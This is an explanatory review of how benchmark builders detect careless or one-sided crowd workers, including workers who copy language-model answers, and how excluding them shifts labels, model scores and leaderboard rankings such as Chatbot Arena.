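Filters that use only a worker's labels can sometimes find a few of the most obviously careless workers. When the task asks for opinions, trying to catch more tends to remove at least as many careful workers as careless ones. Response times and checks for contradictory answers do better in experiments, but they are poor at detecting workers who deliberately give plausible answers, which they can now get from a language model.

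### A test on known spammers

To measure a filter's accuracy, researchers need data in which somebody has already identified the careless workers. Such data are rare, partly because the labels from discarded workers tend to get lost. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and could use only two. In DICES-350, 123 annotators rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the annotators (15%) as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork, and the researchers who ran the survey had marked 40 of the workers (19%).

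Fleisig and colleagues compared four ways of scoring an annotator's reliability:

- **MACE** estimates how often the annotator gives the correct answer instead of spamming.
- **CrowdTruth** multiplies the annotator's agreement with other annotators by their agreement with each item's combined label. Disagreement costs less on items that divide the whole crowd.
- **Cohen's kappa** is agreement corrected for chance, here averaged over the annotator's pairings with everyone else.
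- **Random scores** show what a filter with no information would do.

For each method, the researchers removed more and more of the lowest-scoring annotators and calculated the share of all annotators it had classified correctly. Removing nobody classifies everyone correctly except the spammers, so it scores 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

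On the survey, no filter scored higher than removing nobody, whatever the cutoff. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa scored higher than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators, and they worked best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth soon scored lower than removing nobody as it removed more annotators.

This standard is demanding because it gives equal weight to losing a careful annotator and keeping a spammer. A filter would fail if 40% of the people it removed were spammers, even though that is more than twice the rate from random removal. A benchmark builder with annotators to spare might accept such a filter, as long as the careful people it removed didn't share a particular point of view.

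Fleisig and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between each item's average label after filtering and its average among the genuine annotators. On the survey, removing fewer than 5% of the workers changed this gap little, but removing more widened it. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods. Some widening is inevitable because an average over fewer people is less precise. But the three real filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers to each item, while random removal did not.

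They conclude that removing fewer than 5% of annotators is best. That would be at most six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey. Even if all of those removed were spammers, 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey would remain.

### Why filters miss people who repeat the commonest answer

Most of the spammers in both datasets varied their answers about as much as other workers did and got similar reliability scores. The exceptions, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy, meaning that they kept giving the same answer. MACE gave many of them low scores, while CrowdTruth did so for only some.

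Fleisig and colleagues then repeated the test with artificial spammers. All three filters clearly did better than removing nobody when the spammers answered at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa never did when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all the same-answer spammers in DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

MACE failed there because it has to infer the correct answers from the labels. Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated that answer as correct nearly every time. Fixed spammers appeared to be almost always right, while sincere people with varied opinions appeared to make mistakes. Answers in DICES-350 varied more from item to item, so workers who never changed their answer were often wrong, and MACE could identify them as spammers.

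CrowdTruth failed because it rewards agreement. If most people choose "no" on most items, somebody who always says "no" will agree with them often.

The same explanation doesn't fully work for kappa. A constant answerer has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary, so that worker's average should be low unless genuine annotators also barely agree beyond chance. One possible cause is that the artificial spammers all gave the same answer. Kappa for two such workers is 0 divided by 0, so the result may depend on how the software handled those pairs.

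### Careful people with minority views

Agreement filters can also remove careful people for disagreeing. Suppose 100 careful annotators judge a set of borderline conversations. Eighty rate every conversation safe, and the other 20 apply a stricter standard and rate them all unsafe. Someone who always answers "safe" without reading matches 80% of the careful annotators' answers, and someone who flips a coin matches about half. Each strict annotator matches only about 19% of the other careful annotators' answers.

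A filter based on raw agreement would therefore remove the strict annotators before the coin-flipper, and it might never remove the person who always says "safe". If it removed ten of the strict annotators, the share of careful people who called the conversations unsafe would fall from 20% to 11%. The remaining labels would agree with each other more, which the benchmark's builder could mistake for an improvement in quality.

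This risk is much smaller when items have clear correct answers, because a careful worker has less reason to disagree with everyone else. Both datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used consist of judgments or opinions, so their 5% limit may be too strict for a task such as recognizing birds. The survey also had only 16 answers per person, which is very little data for any filter.

It is also uncertain which workers were spammers. The datasets' creators identified them by hand from evidence such as attention checks, time spent and the labels themselves, and may have marked some careful workers and missed some careless ones. If they marked some workers for repeating an answer, it isn't surprising that the spammers who stood out had low entropy. Fleisig and colleagues suggest improving label-based filters by adding information about how workers did the task, or test questions with clear answers.

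### Do the survey measures work?

Survey researchers have tested a wider range of measures. According to Leiner, Meade and Craig (2012) compared 17 indicators of carelessness among 438 people and found only weak to moderate correlations between the indicators. They argued that three kinds worked best: measures of inconsistent answers, questions about the person's own diligence, and bogus items, which are statements that no attentive person should agree with. But they had no independent evidence of who had been careless, so they relied partly on how well the indicators agreed with one another.

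In *Careless responding in questionnaire measures*, Goldammer, Annen and colleagues (2020) told 359 Swiss conscripts how to answer a 100-item questionnaire, mostly about their platoon leader and their service. One group was told to answer carefully. A second group could choose any option on half of the items in each scale, and a third group had to give the opposite of their real answer on half of the items.

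The researchers scored each measure on the scale Leiner used, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. The longest run of identical answers scored 0.44, no better than guessing. The standard deviation of a person's answers, with low values treated as suspicious, scored 0.35, worse than guessing, because the careless groups varied their answers more than the careful group did. The best measures scored 0.94. One was personal reliability, which splits the items on each topic into two halves and checks whether a person's scores on the halves match.

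Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, objected that the experiment had induced the wrong kind of carelessness. People have to read a question to give the opposite of their real answer. Both sets of instructions also made people's answers inconsistent, so there was almost no repetition for the repetition measures to detect. The objection is persuasive. The experiment shows that these measures miss inconsistent answering, but not whether they detect people who repeat an answer to save effort.

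Denison and Wiernik suggested giving people a realistic goal, such as finishing as fast as possible while appearing careful. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) used nearly this instruction. In two of its experiments, conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for promotion and rated his personality on 60 items. One group answered carefully. The other two had to finish quickly without getting caught, one from the beginning and the other only for the last third of the items. One experiment used items worded in both directions, and the other used items worded in only one.

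| Measure | Both directions, careless throughout | Both directions, last third | One direction, careless throughout | One direction, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 0.64 | chance | chance | chance |
| Standard deviation | 0.62 | chance | chance | worse than chance |
| Response time | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.85 | chance |
| Personal reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with other people's answers | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
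| Three bogus items | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The two measures of repetition again did poorly. *Careless responding detection revisited* reported that most measures beat chance in most conditions across its experiments, but these two were among the three exceptions. This is stronger evidence than the 2020 result because people could choose their own shortcuts. But telling them not to get caught probably discouraged the most obvious one, clicking the same button every time. Workers who don't expect anyone to check may do that more often.

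Evidence from people who received no such instruction is more favorable. In *More than just noise*, the longest runs of people who failed an attention check averaged about six answers longer than those of people who passed. If run lengths were roughly normally distributed, that difference would give a score of about 0.7 on the scale used in the table. A long run is therefore some evidence of carelessness, but too weak to use alone.

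Personal reliability needs several questions about the same thing, so it doesn't suit benchmarks, where most items are unrelated. The correlation with other people's answers is easier to calculate. It worked well in these experiments, unlike the agreement filters in Fleisig and colleagues' test, probably because everyone was rating the same actor. The actor's performance was designed to suggest particular traits, so careful people had good reason to give similar answers.

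### Combining measures

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers also combined five measures. They set each measure's cutoff to flag 5% of the careful group, and classed anyone who failed at least one measure as careless. This caught 96% of the careless people but also flagged 21% of the careful ones. When they set each cutoff to flag 1% of the careful group instead, the combination caught 75% of the careless people and flagged 4% of the careful ones.

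In a crowd of 1,000 workers, 100 of them careless, the looser rule would catch 96 careless workers and wrongly exclude 189 careful ones. The stricter rule would catch 75 careless workers and wrongly exclude 36 careful ones. About two-thirds of the workers it flagged would be careless, compared with about one-third under the looser rule. Benchmark builders should therefore limit false exclusions across the whole set of checks, since the false exclusions allowed by each check can add up.

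Researchers can also fit a statistical model that sorts people into an attentive group, whose answers depend on what the questions say, and a careless group, whose answers depend only on which options they prefer. The model gives a probability that each person is careless. Researchers still have to decide how high that probability must be to exclude someone, but they don't have to choose a cutoff for each measure.

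Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, tested a mixture model on simulated surveys of 500 people, 10% of them careless. It detected several kinds of carelessness well when the survey had enough varied questions, especially when some were worded in each direction. Straight-liners, who give the same answer to every question, were harder to detect. When all the questions were worded in one direction and closely tied to the trait they measured, the model's average estimate of the careless share fell as low as 6%. Careful people also tend to repeat their answers on such questions, so the model classified some straight-liners as careful.

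The researchers then applied the model to real answers from four online platforms. It classed 47% of the Mechanical Turk workers as attentive on questions about extraversion and 59% on questions about openness, but 86% of the same workers passed at least four of five attention checks. The estimated share of careless workers in this group therefore ranged from 14% to 53%, depending on the method. The model's classifications varied more between platforms than the attention check results did, which fits other evidence that some platforms attract more careless workers. But Uglanova and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which method is more accurate.

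Without a reliable estimate of what share of workers are careless, benchmark builders can't use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a suspicious worker is to be careless.

### What completion time can miss

In Leiner's experiments, completion time was the best measure that didn't require adding questions. He scored each person by dividing the typical time for each page by the time that person took, capping the result at 3, and averaging over the pages. A score of 2 means the person worked about twice as fast as usual. Leiner recommends treating scores above 2 as particularly suspicious, except when questions test knowledge, because experts can answer those quickly.

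Filtering by completion time works only if careless people hurry. In one study, Leiner asked some people to fake their answers rather than just rush. Completion time identified about 3% of them, and none of the other measures found a substantial share. Inventing coherent answers requires some attention to the questions, so Leiner doubts that attention checks would catch these people either.

In a crowdsourced poll by the Pew Research Center, respondents whose answers appeared to be bogus took a median of 701 seconds to finish, compared with 489 for everyone else. Some may have been doing other things at the same time or struggling to understand the questions. The study defined speeding as finishing in under three minutes when the median was seven, and a rule excluding speeders would have missed 87% of the bogus respondents across all the study's samples.

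Attention checks vary widely in accuracy. Leiner tested one that hid an unusual instruction in a block of text, and it flagged 99% of the people he had asked to be careless but also 41% of those who were answering normally. Evidently, many people skip instructions that look routine but still read the questions. In another of his studies, three bogus items were much more accurate, flagging 92% of the careless group with few false alarms. The bogus items in the 2024 experiments were less accurate, perhaps because those participants were trying not to get caught.

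### Workers who stop reading partway through

Most filters give each worker one score for the whole job, which hides changes in effort. In *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) analyzed data from nine online surveys and found that people's response behavior varied considerably within a single survey, so they looked for speeding on individual pages as well as over the whole questionnaire.

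Averaging response times over a whole questionnaire can miss people who are careless on only some pages. In the 2020 experiment with conscripts, the careless groups alternated between pages of careful and careless answers. A rule that flagged anyone who averaged less than two seconds per item over the whole questionnaire caught none of them. Applied to single pages, the same rule caught between 33% and 79% of the careless people who could choose any option, depending on the page, and flagged at most 2% of the careful group. Goldammer and colleagues' table shows a similar loss of accuracy when people became careless only for the last third, because their average response time still included their earlier careful answers.

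The statistical measures used on benchmark labels have this problem too. Suppose a worker gets 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" items right for the first two-thirds of a job, then says "yes" to everything. Over the whole job, they label 93% of the "yes" items and 60% of the "no" items correctly. The careful but generous worker discussed earlier had almost the same rates, 95% and 60%, so a model that uses only the overall rates would treat the two alike.

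Dividing the job into thirds distinguishes the two workers. The generous worker's rates stay about the same, while the other worker's accuracy on "no" items drops from 90% to zero in the last third. The builder can then discard only that worker's labels from the last third and keep the rest. Each third needs enough "no" items for this to work. If it has only two, a careful worker who gets 60% of "no" items right would miss both 16% of the time.

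More complex models can estimate when each person became careless. Uglanova and colleagues note that these models let a researcher judge individual answers but are harder to use. For a long annotation job, comparing blocks of a few hundred items is a simpler first step.

### When a language model chooses the answers

A worker can also avoid reading the items by asking a language model to label them. Measures of one-sidedness will often miss this because the model's answers depend on the content. If a set contains equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items and the model is fairly accurate, the worker's answers will be split roughly evenly, as a careful worker's would be. The worker may also pass a balanced qualification test and hidden gold questions.

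It is hard to tell from multiple-choice labels how often workers use a language model to answer, since a click on "yes" doesn't show whether a person or a model chose it. Completion time may not help either, because a worker who copies items into a chatbot could take as long as someone who reads them, and a program can wait before submitting an answer. Uglanova and colleagues discuss the related problem of programs that fill in web surveys automatically, and cite evidence that statistical models of careless answering may help to detect them. But a program that reads and answers the questions is likely to be harder to detect than one that ignores them.

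A good model may answer factual questions more accurately than a tired worker, so its labels can still be useful if the builder only needs correct answers. But they are unsuitable for recording what people think or for checking a model against independent human judgment, even when they look reasonable.

When workers rely on the same model, their mistakes also become less independent. Suppose three workers are each right 90% of the time on yes/no questions. A majority vote is right 97% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time if two of them submit the same model's answers, because those two always outvote the third. An agreement filter would also give its lowest score to the third worker, the only one who read the questions, because the other two agree on every item.

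Comparing workers' mistakes can provide some evidence of copying. If two workers are each 90% accurate and answer 200 gold questions independently, both would be wrong on about two of them. If they instead submit answers from the same 90% accurate model, both would be wrong on about 20. Benchmark builders could also run widely used models on the gold questions and compare the models' mistakes with each worker's.

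A badly worded question can mislead people and models alike, so a worker who makes the same mistakes as a model did not necessarily use it. Shared mistakes are more informative on questions that most careful workers get right but a particular model gets wrong. There will be fewer such questions as models improve. Different models, or the same model with different instructions, may make different mistakes, so a worker who passes this check could still be using a model.

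## How does excluding one-sided workers change a benchmark's labels and scores?

When workers' labels are a benchmark's correct answers, excluding one-sided workers mainly changes how many items get each label, which raises or lowers the scores of AI systems that lean toward one answer. When workers rate or compare AI systems directly, and the builder assigns items and sides at random, excluding one-sided workers mainly widens the gaps between systems. Both effects follow from simple arithmetic, but researchers have rarely measured them, and none of the studies below compares a ranking of AI systems with and without the one-sided workers.

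### Tilted labels and blurred labels

In the earlier example, a majority vote by three workers who are each 80% accurate was correct 89.6% of the time. Replacing one of them with an always-yes worker raised the vote's accuracy to 96% on "yes" items but lowered it to 64% on "no" items. Replacing one with a coin-flipper instead lowered it to 80% on both.

The third worker decides the label only when the two careful workers disagree, which happens on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of items. The always-yes worker makes all of these labels "yes", while the coin-flipper splits them evenly between "yes" and "no". Workers who always give the same answer therefore bias the labels toward that answer, while workers who answer at random add errors in both directions. The table shows the results when "yes" is the true answer to 70% of the items.

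| Workers | Items labeled "yes" | Correct labels | Wrong labels among true "no" items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three careful | 66% | 90% | 10% |
| Two careful, one coin-flipper | 62% | 80% | 20% |
| Two careful, one always "yes" | 78% | 86% | 36% |

The always-yes worker lowers overall accuracy less than the coin-flipper does, because settling every disagreement as "yes" is right 70% of the time on this set. But more than a third of the true "no" items now have the wrong label, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

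Deleting the always-yes worker's answers leaves two careful workers, who are tied on 32% of the items. If the builder breaks the ties at random, the labels are the same on average as with the coin-flipper. The tilt disappears, but accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. Asking another careful worker about the tied items brings accuracy back to 89.6%, but requires one extra label for about a third of the items. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends that builders who remove an annotator mark that person's items for re-annotation.

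### From labels to scores

Suppose two AI systems each answer 83% of these items correctly. The first leans toward "yes" and gets 95% of the "yes" items and 55% of the "no" items right. The second leans toward "no" and gets 80% and 90% right. A third system says "yes" to everything. If the systems' mistakes are unrelated to the workers' mistakes, their scores are:

| Source of the labels | Leans toward "yes" | Leans toward "no" | Always says "yes" |
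|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Three careful workers | 76% | 76% | 66% |
| Two careful, one coin-flipper | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Two careful, one always "yes" | 79% | 73% | 78% |

Blurred labels treat the first two systems alike. If each label is correct with probability r, whatever the true answer, a system with true accuracy a gets a score of:

score = (1 − r) + (2r − 1) × a

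The score depends only on a, so the order of the systems stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. A true difference of ten points becomes 7.9 points with three careful workers and 6 points when the coin-flipper replaces one of them, so the builder needs more items to detect it.

Labels skewed toward "yes" can change how systems rank. With the always-yes worker's votes included, the first system scores almost seven points higher than the second, though the two are equally accurate. The system that says "yes" to everything also overtakes the second. Replacing the one-sided worker with a careful one removes the gap between the first two systems and puts the second back ahead of the system that always says "yes".

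Real benchmarks can depart from this arithmetic if a system was trained on labels from the same workers. Builders often split one set of labels into training and test sets. A system trained on labels tilted toward one answer can learn to favor that answer, which raises its score on a test with the same tilt.

### Models that match a constant answer

A score means little unless the reader knows what a constant answer would score. In the shopping benchmark by Yang and colleagues, for example, the third question is whether a written comparison of two products justifies a change in what the customer wants. The label is positive for 1,302 of the 1,826 test items, so a model that always gave the positive answer would be right 71.30% of the time.

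Yang and colleagues also report F1, a measure that combines two rates. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of truly positive items that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers positively has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, 0.7130. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.7130 / 1.7130, or 83.25%.

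Two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, both had an accuracy of 71.30% and an F1 of 83.24%. Unless the scoring mishandled some responses, these figures mean that both models answered "yes" or "maybe yes" to almost every item. An accuracy of 71.30% means 524 mistakes. F1 equals 2T / (2T + mistakes), where T is the number of positive items the model got right, so T is about 1,301 out of 1,302. Given 524 mistakes, each model got only about one negative item right. A third model, Falcon-3-7B, had an accuracy of 71.30% and an F1 of 83.25% after training on this benchmark and another dataset about shopping.

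One of the models that also took product images as input did much the same on all four questions:

| Question | Always positive: accuracy and F1 | The model: accuracy and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the customer buy it, given an intention? | 62.12%, 76.64% | 62.01%, 76.55% |
| Would the customer buy it, given a valued feature? | 46.93%, 63.88% | 46.93%, 63.88% |
| Does the comparison justify the change? | 71.30%, 83.25% | 71.27%, 83.22% |
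| Keep looking at similar products? | 37.28%, 54.31% | 37.21%, 54.24% |

Yang and colleagues would presumably have excluded a crowd worker who answered this way, but when the model was tested, it had one of the higher accuracies on the third question. The highest accuracy of any model on that question was 71.41%, which is two more correct answers than always answering "yes" would give.

Two details in the paper obscure this. Yang and colleagues calculated the baseline for always giving the most common answer, 71.80%, from all their labeled items instead of the test set, so the constant models appear to score half a point below the baseline when they actually match it. The paper also calls its F1 column "Macro-F1", which normally means the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative answers. A model that never gives a negative answer has an F1 of 0 for negative answers, so its macro-F1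 would be about 42%. The published figures match F1 for positive answers alone, which is high for a model that always answers "yes" on a set where most answers are positive.

Benchmark builders can avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, or by scoring each model with Raykar and Yu's spammer score, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer.

Workers who always answered "yes" would have raised the share of positive labels, but the high share doesn't prove that any got through the screening, since many of the comparisons may have been reasonable. The published votes suggest that each worker was right about 85% of the time on this question. If an always-yes worker had replaced one of the three on every item, the share of positive labels would have risen from 72% to about 80%, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about eight points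 higher.

### Votes on a leaderboard

Other benchmarks rank AI systems directly from people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested what careless voters could do to this ranking. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. They followed three models:

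| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Chance probably explains much of this. Random votes pull every matchup toward an even split, so a model that won 60% of its votes against another would now win 59%. That narrows the gap but favors neither model. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, so the effect doesn't look steady. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, so a few random results could move them past neighbors with similar scores.

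The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a reasonable stand-in for voters who always click left on a site that assigns sides at random, though it didn't test one-sided voters. A voter who always declares a tie would move the scores closer together by a similar amount, with less random variation, because a tie counts as half a win for each side.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change a ranking of models. Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

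Huang and colleagues changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another by removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%). In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. They had to remove three votes to change which models were in the top five. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.7%) to change the top model.

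The two votes were chosen to change the ranking as much as possible. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and the result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. A few removals can change the leader even when there are no bad voters. The researchers found that removing 17 of 109,892 games would change the top team in a ranking of NBA teams.

A one-sided voter's votes fall both for and against each model, so removing them pushes scores in both directions. When two models are nearly tied, even a small net change can decide which comes first. If the leader changes after a builder excludes one-sided voters, the new order isn't necessarily more accurate. The builder should check whether removing the same number of votes at random changes the leader about as often.

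### Before-and-after comparisons

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that allowing for one-sided workers improves a ranking. When they corrected for position bias, their ranking of 30 photographs by age moved closer to the true order. They judged this from 14 photographs in five closely matched groups. According to the published tallies, the flagged workers had made 1,645 of the 14,011 comparisons (12%).

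The improvement is hard to quantify because the evidence for it comes from groups of photographs where the corrected and uncorrected rankings differed. The study also corrected for the flagged workers instead of removing them.

Excluding workers can change labels much less if a model has already weighted those workers, as happened on Raykar and Yu's real tasks.

*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI-generated videos obey physical laws, such as gravity and the conservation of liquids. Students and graduates, many working for optional course credit, each watched about 13 videos and rated them on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers looked for four signs of carelessness: constant scores, identical scores across different questions about the same video, large differences from other raters, and suspicious behavior during the task. They kept 352 of 459 annotators and 4,576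 of 5,796 completed annotations, which reduced the number of videos with at least two raters from 2,000 to 1,831.

The ranking of eight video models was stable among the annotators the researchers kept. When the researchers split these annotators into random halves 100 times, the two halves' overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.93. Removing a random 30% of annotators typically shifted a model's score by 0.033 points, which is more than the 0.02-point gap between the two lowest-ranked models but far less than the 0.19-point gap between the third and fourth.

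However, these checks don't show how the exclusions affected the results, because they start from the filtered group. People excluded for constant scores share a habit, unlike randomly chosen annotators. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone excluded had given every video a 3. Restoring their ratings would move each model's average 21% of the way toward 3 and shrink the gap between the best and worst models from 0.72 to 0.57 points. The models' order would stay the same on average, because Lin and colleagues assigned videos to annotators at random.

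Such a shift could matter more for the automated judge that Lin and colleagues trained on the human ratings. They report that its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3% overall. In one of their tests, the human average for questions about fluids was 3.57. If a fifth of those ratings had instead come from workers who always answer 3, the average would have been about 3.45, a change of more than 3%. A judge's apparent bias can therefore depend on which workers the benchmark's builder keeps.

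*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports results with and without a filter on the experts who evaluated research pitches. The filter removed raters who averaged less than a minute per pitch, so it targeted speed instead of one-sidedness. With all 48 experts, the majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie. After the filter removed ten experts, the majority vote was right on 39.7% of 68. Chance could easily produce a two-point change with so few pitches, so filtering made no clear difference.

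Publishing both versions also helps readers spot inconsistencies, such as one in the figures for junior raters. Their average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.7%, although the number of raters fell only from 175 to 174. Even if the removed rater had got everything wrong, the average would have risen only to about 25.4%. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, or the two averages must cover different data.

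Yang and colleagues don't report how the labels or model scores would have changed if they had kept the nine one-sided workers. Another benchmark builder could test the effect on labels by comparing the labels produced with and without such workers. Experts would need to judge only the items whose label changed, because unchanged labels don't affect the difference in accuracy. They shouldn't be told which set each label came from. If 500 of 10,000 yes/no labels change, and the new label is right for 350 of them and wrong for 150, excluding the workers has corrected a net 200 labels and raised accuracy by two percentage points.

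Inspecting a random sample is much less efficient. Klie and colleagues found that dataset papers typically checked 200 items to estimate the error rate. If 6% of labels are wrong, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, which is too wide to detect a two-point improvement.

### Why higher agreement proves little

Benchmark builders often support their exclusions by showing that agreement went up. This is weak evidence if they used agreement to choose what to exclude. Suppose three people flip coins to label 1,000 yes/no items. All three will agree on about 250. If the builder keeps only those items, agreement becomes perfect, but about half of the labels are still wrong.

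A similar circularity affects the agreement scores in *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*. The researchers removed annotators who failed test questions with obvious answers, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. These rules reduced 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. They then discarded every questionnaire whose Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.4 or less. That left 431,800 annotations, and average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

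Failing the test questions is independent evidence of carelessness, and removing people who failed them may well have improved the labels. But the last two rules would raise measured agreement even if nobody had been careless. The researchers report agreement only for the whole process, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from better annotators.

Benchmark builders can reduce the circularity by using half of the items to decide whom to exclude and the other half to measure agreement. This removes the effect of workers who agreed by chance, but if the exclusion step selects workers who share a bias, they will still agree with one another on the second half.

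Raw agreement can fall when a builder correctly excludes a one-sided worker. If "yes" is the true answer to 90% of the items, a careful worker who is right 80% of the time says "yes" to 74% of them, and so matches an always-yes worker 74% of the time. Two such careful workers match each other only 68% of the time. Correcting agreement for chance solves this problem.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and as much time as they wanted. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was at most about 0.27 on each aspect of the answers.

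Filtering out items with low agreement also tends to leave a benchmark with easier items. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* removed explanations whose quality ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25 to keep the remaining opinions reasonably consistent, leaving 718 explanations. This kind of filtering can raise a system's score even if no label becomes more accurate. Suppose workers agree on 62% of a benchmark's items, and a model matches 80% of those labels and 60% of the rest. The model scores 72% on the full benchmark and 80% after the builder drops the disputed items.

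Klie and colleagues advise finding out why annotators disagree before filtering on disagreement. They prefer clarifying the guidelines to deleting difficult items, because unclear instructions can make careful annotators look inconsistent.

### What papers report

Readers often can't judge the effect of exclusions because the papers say too little about them. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that had introduced text datasets, of which 314 used people to label, write or check the data. Among those with human work:

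- 52% described no way of selecting, training or otherwise managing annotators.
- 13% reported removing annotators who did poor work.
- 9% reported using questions with known answers to check annotators.
- 9% reported filtering items by agreement.

When several labels had to be combined into one, 46% of the papers didn't clearly explain how this was done. Majority voting was the most common method, at 34%. Only two papers used Dawid and Skene's method, and one used MACE, but only to remove spammers. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers.

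These figures are based only on what researchers reported, so some may have removed careless workers without mentioning it. One researcher did all the coding, and the overall ratings are partly a matter of judgment. The sample ends in November 2022 and came from leading conferences and a list of popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues expect practice elsewhere to be worse.

Some recent papers give much more detail but still leave important gaps. Lin and colleagues report how many annotators, annotations and labels they kept, and how many videos still had two raters. Yang and colleagues publish tallies for nine excluded workers, which few other benchmark builders do. But their agreement table covers 14,000 items per question, their final-label table covers 9,380, and the benchmark has about 8,980. They don't explain the differences, so readers can't tell whether they discarded items, combined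 separate rounds of labeling or did something else.

Klie and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's raw labels along with the final ones. For one-sided workers, this should include the labels the builder rejected, the reason for each exclusion, and a random code in place of each worker's identity. Adding the order of the items, the response times and the side on which each option appeared would let other researchers check whether a one-sided tally has an innocent cause. Researchers also need the rejected labels to test whether a filter catches the right people.

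Publishing model scores both with and without the excluded workers takes little extra work once the labels exist. It also makes it harder for a benchmark's builders to pick an exclusion cutoff after seeing which one favors a particular model. If both versions rank the models the same way, readers don't have to decide whether each excluded worker was careless. If the rankings differ, expert labels on the disputed items are a better basis for choosing between them than agreement among workers.
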